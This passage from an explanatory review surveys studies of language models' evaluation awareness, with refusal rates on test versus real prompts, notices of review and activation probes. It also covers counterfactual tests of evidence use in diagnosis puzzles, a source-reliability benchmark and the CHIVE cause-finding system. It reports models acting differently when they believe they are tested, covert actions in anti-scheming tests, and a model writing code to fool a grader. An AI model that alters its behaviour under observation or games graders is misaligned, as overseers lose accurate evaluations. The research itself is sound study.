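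The result about prompt type comes from 2,400 of the responses. Jonnalagadda took 100 test prompts and 100 real-use prompts from Needham's collection and gave each to six models twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with a notice that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review it and compare it with behaviour in ordinary use. The table averages over both versions.

| Model | Test prompts refused | Real-use prompts refused | Difference in points (95% interval) |
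|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.5% | 3.5% | 13.0 (7.5 to 18.5) |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0% | 3.5% | 12.5 (6.5 to 18.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 10.5% | 11.0 (4.0 to 18.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 3.5% | 9.5 (4.0 to 15.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 9.0 (4.5 to 13.5) |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5% | 8.0% | 7.5 (1.5 to 14.0) |

All the differences except Kimi's pass a Holm correction for multiple tests. But the intervals are about as narrow as they would be if each model's 400 responses were independent. The responses come from only 200 prompts, each in two versions, and a model usually treated both versions alike, so the intervals should probably be about a third wider. With that change, the differences for Opus and Qwen would still pass the correction, but the one for GPT-5.5 probably would not.

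The two sets of prompts also contain different kinds of requests, which is a larger problem. About half of the test prompts test safety, and many of those are likely to be refused. The rest test capabilities such as knowledge, and five of the six models almost never refused them, even less often than they refused real users. For those five models, the whole difference in refusals therefore comes from the safety prompts. A matched baseline would compare the safety prompts with equally harmful requests from real users. Jonnalagadda accepts that the experiment can't distinguish a model recognizing a test from one reacting to the prompt's topic or format.

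The evidence on stated awareness comes from adding the notice. In the first experiment, this raised the share of Qwen's chains of thought that mentioned an evaluation from 7% to 45%. The share rose by 8 points for Opus and 5 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for Kimi. Jonnalagadda then tested whether refusals changed more on prompts where the notice had led Qwen to mention an evaluation than on prompts where Qwen never mentioned one. The first sample suggested that they did. Jonnalagadda then wrote down a plan for a second test and repeated the comparison on new safety prompts.

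| Change in Qwen's refusals after the notice | First sample | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where it began to mention an evaluation | +24 points (63 prompts) | +20 points (100 prompts) |
| Prompts where it never mentioned one | +2 points (62 prompts) | +22 points (92 prompts) |
| Difference (95% interval) | +22 (1 to 43) | −2 (−18 to 14) |

Refusals rose by about the same amount in both samples when Qwen mentioned the evaluation, but when it didn't, they barely changed in the first sample and rose by 22 points in the second. The report follows its plan and treats the first result as a false positive. That is reasonable, though the second sample is still consistent with refusals rising 14 points more when Qwen mentions the evaluation.

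The labels could also have hidden a link. Jonnalagadda counted only the kinds of statement that a labelling model identified reliably. In a sample of 166 responses that people also labelled, people confirmed 105 mentions, of which 61 were of these kinds. Some responses in the "never mentioned" group therefore probably did mention a test, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

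The report's most striking figure is for Opus, and it is also the least secure. On 65 safety prompts where Opus never mentioned an evaluation, the notice lowered its refusals from 58.5% to 24.6%. But in another part of the first experiment, Opus received the same notice with 125 safety prompts from the same dataset, and its refusal rate didn't change (interval −10 to +13 points). Jonnalagadda attributes the contrast to averaging over other kinds of prompt, but that can't explain a zero on safety prompts alone. In the third experiment, with 297 safety prompts, refusals fell by 6.7 points for Opus and rose by 5.4 for Qwen, while the other four models showed no clear change. The finding that Opus and Qwen moved in opposite directions is fairly credible, but the 34-point drop for Opus isn't.

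The claim that prompt type is the more reliable predictor therefore rests on figures that aren't directly comparable. Those for prompt type compare refusals between different requests, while those for stated awareness compare changes on the same request. A fairer test would put both into one regression, with the harmfulness of each request held fixed. It would also need more responses that mention an evaluation, because in the experiment on prompt type, the four models whose reasoning was available mentioned one in at most 3% of their responses under the neutral instruction. The report does establish the narrower point that a notice about testing can change how often a model refuses even when the labels show no mention of testing in its reasoning, so a count of such mentions can miss the change.

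### Awareness inside the model

A model's internal activations can differ between tests and real use when its text doesn't. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations. The resulting direction is much like the one Cox and colleagues used to find answers settled before the reasoning began. At the best layer of each model, it separated real conversations from prompts in the honesty test with an AUC above 0.7. Those two sets also differ in topic and style, which may explain part of the separation.

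Heidari and colleagues then checked whether models voiced suspicion on the prompts that looked most test-like internally. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model. This is not strong evidence of a disconnect, because a rare statement can't correlate strongly with anything. If each response counts separately, a perfect link would give a correlation of only about 0.4 for the model that voiced suspicion most often, and 0.07 for the one that did so least. The comparison with random directions is more informative. For four of the six models, the best random direction did at least as well.

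When Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Shifting activations along this direction can thus cause a model to say that it is being tested, although the direction hardly predicts when a model will say so without the shift.

Other experiments measured models' actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), cited by both Li and colleagues and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that changing reasoning models' internal representation of being tested altered how often they complied with harmful requests. According to Jonnalagadda, the size and direction of the effect depended on the model, as they did with the notice. These results are better evidence that awareness matters than any comparison of test prompts with real ones, because the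 request stays the same. That conclusion assumes that the altered representation is of testing itself and not of something that accompanies it, such as formality.

Experiments disagree on whether a model's written statements about being tested affect its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whose work Jonnalagadda describes, added or removed such statements in the reasoning of eight open models. Adding them had a tiny effect on the models' answers, and removing them had a small one. When models raised the suspicion unprompted, the distribution of their answers differed by at most 3.7 points. But in tests of models trained not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that statements about evaluation affected how often a model took covert actions. The studies measured different behaviour in different models, so statements that hardly affect answers to ordinary test questions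 could still affect what a model does when it has an opportunity to act covertly.

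## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer follows

The researchers who added and removed statements about being tested wanted to know whether those statements affected the model's answers. Conditional rates can't show this. To learn whether a model used a cue, a researcher has to change the cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. In the invented example of the code patches, the researcher would show the model the same patch under another programmer's name.

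Researchers have tested stated reasons this way for several years. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) names two such methods: the Counterfactual Test (Atanasova et al., 2023) and the Correlational Counterfactual Test (Siegel et al., 2024). Some newer experiments vary evidence whose value is known in advance, so they can also show whether a model is right to respond to it.

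### Medical findings that arrive one at a time

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into diagnostic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a model ten possible diagnoses, then the patient's findings one by one, about 26 per case. After each finding, the model can wait or give a final diagnosis.

The study doesn't score individual findings. It marks the point in each case at which the findings so far rule out all nine wrong diagnoses:

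t* = the smallest t for which only the correct diagnosis is compatible with findings 1 to t

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol each located this point independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three chose the same finding. On average, that finding was about the 21st. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases, and a majority accepted the annotation in 94% of the cases.

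One patient had been losing hearing in his right ear for a year. The first eight findings, including a thickened eardrum and muddy material in the middle ear, fit more than one diagnosis. The ninth is a tangle of fungal threads seen under the microscope, which leaves a fungus ball as the only remaining diagnosis, so t* is 9.

This measure treats the first eight findings alike, although some of them probably ruled out more diagnoses than others. Counting the diagnoses each finding eliminates would give each one its own value, but Feng and colleagues annotated only the end point. The models could evidently use the decisive finding when they saw it. In cases where a model had originally answered too early, seeing that finding raised its average probability for the correct diagnosis by 25 to 33 points. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points when the researchers blocked early answers,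 so that the models always saw the decisive finding before answering.

They also tested text that should make no difference. They stopped each case at several points and continued it two ways, once by repeating an earlier finding and once by adding an irrelevant remark such as "The weather is sunny today." The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Sometimes it gave two different diagnoses, and sometimes it gave a diagnosis in one version and waited in the other.

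These percentages don't show how often useless text changed a diagnosis, because there was no third version with nothing added. A repeated finding isn't quite empty either, since a model could read it as a second measurement that confirms the first. Another of their tests is easier to interpret. Reassigning the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses changed the final outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases, and the letters say nothing about the patient. (If a model's answers also vary between identical runs, the letters account for only part of this.)

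For each of 318 cases, Feng and colleagues picked a wrong diagnosis and wrote two findings that supported it, one weakly and one strongly. Both findings described the same type of clinical event in the same format. In the fungus ball case, the strong finding was an ear pressure test result that suggested trapped fluid, which would explain the hearing loss but not the fungus.

When the misleading finding came early in the case, all nine models reached fewer correct diagnoses with the strong version than with the weak one. The loss was largest for Qwen3.6-27B, at 26.7 points (95% interval 23.1 to 30.0), and smallest for Qwen3-8B, at 1.0. These figures leave out any harm that the weak version did. Qwen3-8B lost little because it had almost no accuracy to lose, not because it resisted the misleading evidence. In the original cases, it answered too early 99.1% of the time, and only 10.9% of its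 diagnoses were correct, about as many as guessing among ten would produce.

A doctor who sees signs of fluid should consider fluid more likely until something rules it out, even if those signs later prove misleading. So it could be reasonable that the strong version of the misleading finding immediately raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than the weak version did. The effect at the end of the case is harder to defend. After all the original findings had arrived, including the decisive one, the wrong diagnosis was still 4 to 13 points more probable with the strong version. When the misleading finding arrived after the decisive one, the correct diagnosis ranked first less often with the strong version, by 4 to 18 points.

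Reasoning before each response made the models more likely to answer too early. Feng and colleagues tested seven models with reasoning switched on, and these did so in 94% to 99.7% of cases. The share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's diagnoses that were correct fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

None of this tests a cited finding, because the models were told in the prompt to give no explanation. A researcher could test one by asking the model which finding had decided the diagnosis, replacing that finding with a normal result and running the case again.

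### Swapping the records of two sources

A medical finding's meaning, wording and place in the sequence can all affect the answer at once. *What Counts as Evidence?* uses 500 invented scenarios that are simple enough to vary one thing at a time.

In one of them, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00. Of two later sources, the first reports that the binder is in the upper cabinet and the second that it is in the lower cabinet. The first source was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports that someone checked, and the second in 4 of 8. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00.

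The researchers then exchange the two records, so that the second source is the one with 7 correct reports out of 8, and ask again. A model that relies on the records should now favour the lower cabinet. Over all the scenarios,

swap effect = share choosing the second source's answer when it has the better record − share choosing it when it has the worse record

The model also has to identify which source has the better record. This happens in a separate conversation because having just named the better source might make the model more likely to rely on it.

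The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the model's choice changed when the same paragraphs appeared in a different order. A positive figure means the model favoured the account that came first, and a negative figure means it favoured the one that came last.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Swap effect (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
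|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 39.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 14.0 |
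| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.0% | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.0% | too few valid answers | too few valid answers |

The swap effects of the first eight models cover the whole range from 0 to 100. These models nearly always identify the better source, so misidentifying it can't explain the small effects. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap, its effect was still 0.7 points.

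The benchmark doesn't mark any of these choices as wrong, since the scenario never settles where the binder is. But we can work out how much other evidence a model would need to justify ignoring the records. Taken at face value, a source that is right 7 times out of 8 has a likelihood ratio of 7 for whatever it reports, and a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. Let k be the odds in favour of the upper cabinet from everything else in the scenario. Then

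odds for the upper cabinet before the swap = 7k

odds for the upper cabinet after the swap = k/7

The better-supported answer changes whenever k is between 1/7 and 7, so a model that never changes its choice is acting as if the rest of the evidence favoured one location by more than 7 to 1. A model might reasonably keep its answer in some scenarios, because the trusted record from 10:00 is also evidence, and the ratio of 7 is slightly too high given that the current evidence shows only part of the binder's label. But effects of 0 and 100 can't both be right, because the models saw the same scenarios.

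The researchers also tried to get three Qwen models to use the records by adding text just before the final question. The table gives the swap effect over all 500 scenarios.

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
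| The same facts, arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The same arrangement and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule listed each source's past reliability among the things to consider, without saying which answer was right. This is close to telling the models to use the cue, so they shouldn't be credited with discovering its value. But the result shows that the two larger models could use the records all along and mostly hadn't. The smallest model didn't use the records even with the rule, although the rule made its answers depend more on whether two reports came from separate evidence.

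### Predictive or not, used or not

In the lens model, a cue can have validity, weight, both or neither. Two cues from the binder benchmark illustrate all four combinations.

| | The model uses the cue | The model does not use the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is predictive | A source's record, for GPT-6 Sol: exchanging the records always reversed the choice | A source's record, for Qwen3.8-27B: it knew the better source 99.5% of the time, and exchanging the records changed nothing |
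| The cue is not predictive | The order of the paragraphs, for Qwen3.5-27B: reordering moved its choices by 43.7 points | The order of the paragraphs, for GPT-6 Sol: reordering moved its choices by 0.2 points |

A source's record is predictive here only because the researchers wrote the scenarios that way. With real sources, someone would have to check this against outcomes, using the two-by-two table, because changing a cue shows only whether the model's answer depends on it.

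The wording of an explanation doesn't show whether the cited evidence is good or whether the model used it. Qwen3.8-27B could write that the binder is in the upper cabinet because the first source has the better record. That record would be good evidence of where the binder is, even if the model chose its answer for a different reason. GPT-6 Sol could write the same sentence and have chosen its answer because of the record.

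The remedy depends on which combination applies. If a model neglects a good cue, an instruction may help, as it did for two of the Qwen models. If it relies on a worthless cue, the user can remove it or cancel it out, for example by asking the question with the paragraphs in both orders. If it mentions a worthless cue but doesn't use it, the answer is unharmed, though the mention may make a reader too confident.

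### Agents that search for the cause

In both experiments, the researchers knew in advance which cue they wanted to vary. But when a model does something odd with an ordinary prompt, the cause could be anything in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme that looks for such causes automatically, in four steps.

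1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out behaviour that it finds surprising.
3. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers and compares how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

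One investigation concerned a mistake Gemma-3-27B made when a user asked it to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

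The names misled Gemma, even though the arithmetic was available to it. Other causes were harder to guess. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

Each investigation costs about one or two dollars and produces an explanation and a set of measured experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trust only the experiments, because they expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard the results in between.

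Leaving this gap is sensible because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the behaviour occurs about half the time, chance alone can shift the difference between two sets of 30 answers by about 25 points in either direction. A measured change of 50 points is therefore almost certainly real, but an edit that counts as having no effect could still have a moderate one.

### What a reader of the transcript already knows

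Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 received the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could consult one of the tools up to five times.

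None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions, whether the model under study was Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings.

The comparison has to be with a predictor that sees only the transcript, because the transcript alone can reveal a lot about the cause. Anyone who reads randomNum(max, min) next to a wrong range may suspect that the names caused the error. For this example, the natural-language autoencoder reported that Gemma was "likely generating a random integer between min and max". That is correct and useful, and it would look like a success for the tool if nobody had checked how well Opus could do without it. The transcript-only predictor provides a baseline, like the accuracy without an explanation in Mayne and colleagues'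 formula, and we should credit the tool only for improving on it.

The tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out editing the prompt and steering activations, because a predictor that can intervene can run the experiment and see the answer.

They also examined why the tools didn't help. The output almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder stated outright that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The predictor therefore had to guess at causes from things that occurred together, and the output sometimes helped it and sometimes misled it.

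The tools may still be useful despite this result. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues say that most behaviours in their data are simple, such as coding mistakes, while the company uses the tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may be easier to recognise in activations. Researchers can also use the tools to look for signs of what a model knew or believed, and such findings aren't always claims about causes. But most of the company's published case studies don't compare the tools with someone who read only the transcript, so it's usually unclear how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive, which seems right because the tools failed where researchers could check them.

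How well a transcript-only baseline performs also depends on the method used to read the transcript. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks about chains of thought and compared GPT-5.2, which read the text, with much simpler methods. The simpler methods were a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which Patil used as a reference for film reviews and news, and probes trained on the model's activations. The best simple method beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The researchers favoured tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly, so this result doesn't show how often simple methods do better in general. The simple methods were also trained on labelled examples of each task, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most.

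One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. This can be hard to tell. In one example, Qwen checked its solution 13 times without changing it. The researchers had Qwen continue each passage 50 times and kept it as a "yes" only if at least 45 of the continuations stopped within the next 20 to 60 tokens. They balanced the test set by length because longer passages are more likely to be near the end of the reasoning, and a classifier could otherwise succeed by measuring length.

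Half of the test passages were about to end, so the correct answer for them was "yes". When the labelled examples and settings came from other kinds of problem, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" for at least 93% of all the passages. Even if it answered "yes" for every passage that was about to end, it also did so for at least 86% of those that weren't, so a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.16. The probes ranked the same passages with an AUC above 0.90.

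The word-based classifier is the more informative comparison because it uses only the text. Where it beats GPT-5.2, the text must contain information that GPT-5.2 missed. A probe that beats GPT-5.2 therefore hasn't necessarily found anything in the activations that is absent from the text. To show that, it would have to beat the word-based classifier too. This makes the lack of improvement in the CHIVE experiment more convincing, because the tools failed to meet a standard that a better reader of the transcript would have raised.

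### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. After a model answered, they showed it a proposed edit to the prompt and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

Both models became better at predicting the results of new investigations, including some based on prompts from a different source. They also improved on a task that wasn't in the training data, where the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model has to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Earlier training methods had mostly started from hints and generalised poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite one by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points in the hint setting and 2 points on more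 general questions.

The models may have learned which kinds of edit usually matter, as an outside observer could, without learning to observe their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. An explanation in the model's own words would be more useful, because it could include a cause that nobody had thought to test. Training models to write such explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

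### Edits that change more than the cue

Editing a prompt can make it unnatural, so the model may respond to its oddness rather than to the changed evidence. An edit can also change several cues at once. Both problems occur, and the experiments differ in how well they guard against them.

CHIVE mostly starts from real prompts, which helps, but its agents can still make clumsy edits. Karvonen and colleagues had language models filter out edits that changed several things at once, as well as unstable behaviour, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small rewording. Their conclusions were the same without the filters. A better safeguard is to change the same cue in several ways. Renaming max and min to a and b removes their meaning, but it also makes the names shorter. The agent found that the neutral names "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed Gemma's mistake,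 while "upper" and "lower" brought it back, so the length of the names can't explain the pattern.

Feng and colleagues compared two misleading findings inserted at the same place, so any disturbance from the insertion should largely cancel out. They used three models to check whether the original decisive finding was still decisive, and all three classified it as decisive in 553 of the 1,050 cases. The researchers then chose 318 of these by hand. If they favored cases with especially persuasive misleading findings, the losses would be smaller in an ordinary sample.

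The binder benchmark shows most clearly why such controls matter. Adding irrelevant text reduced the influence of paragraph order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0, while restating the facts at similar length reduced it to 6.6. About three-quarters of the improvement from restating the facts therefore came from adding any text at all. For the sources' records, irrelevant text had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the restated facts.

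The benchmark also includes 80 scenarios in more natural prose. GPT-5.4's swap effect was 6.3 points in the controlled scenarios and 16.2 in these, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 33.0 to 27.8. GPT-6 Sol stayed at 100 and Qwen3.8-27B at 0. Wording evidently affects how much some models rely on a source's record, but it doesn't remove the gap between identifying the better source and relying on it.

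These controls protect against crediting a cue with an effect it didn't have. It is harder to avoid missing a cue that matters, because removing it may change nothing. Suppose a model approves any patch that is small or comes from a trusted programmer. If a small patch comes from that programmer, enlarging it won't change the answer, and neither will changing the programmer's name. Each cue looks unused unless the test changes both at once. A filter that discards edits for changing several things at once could discard that test too.
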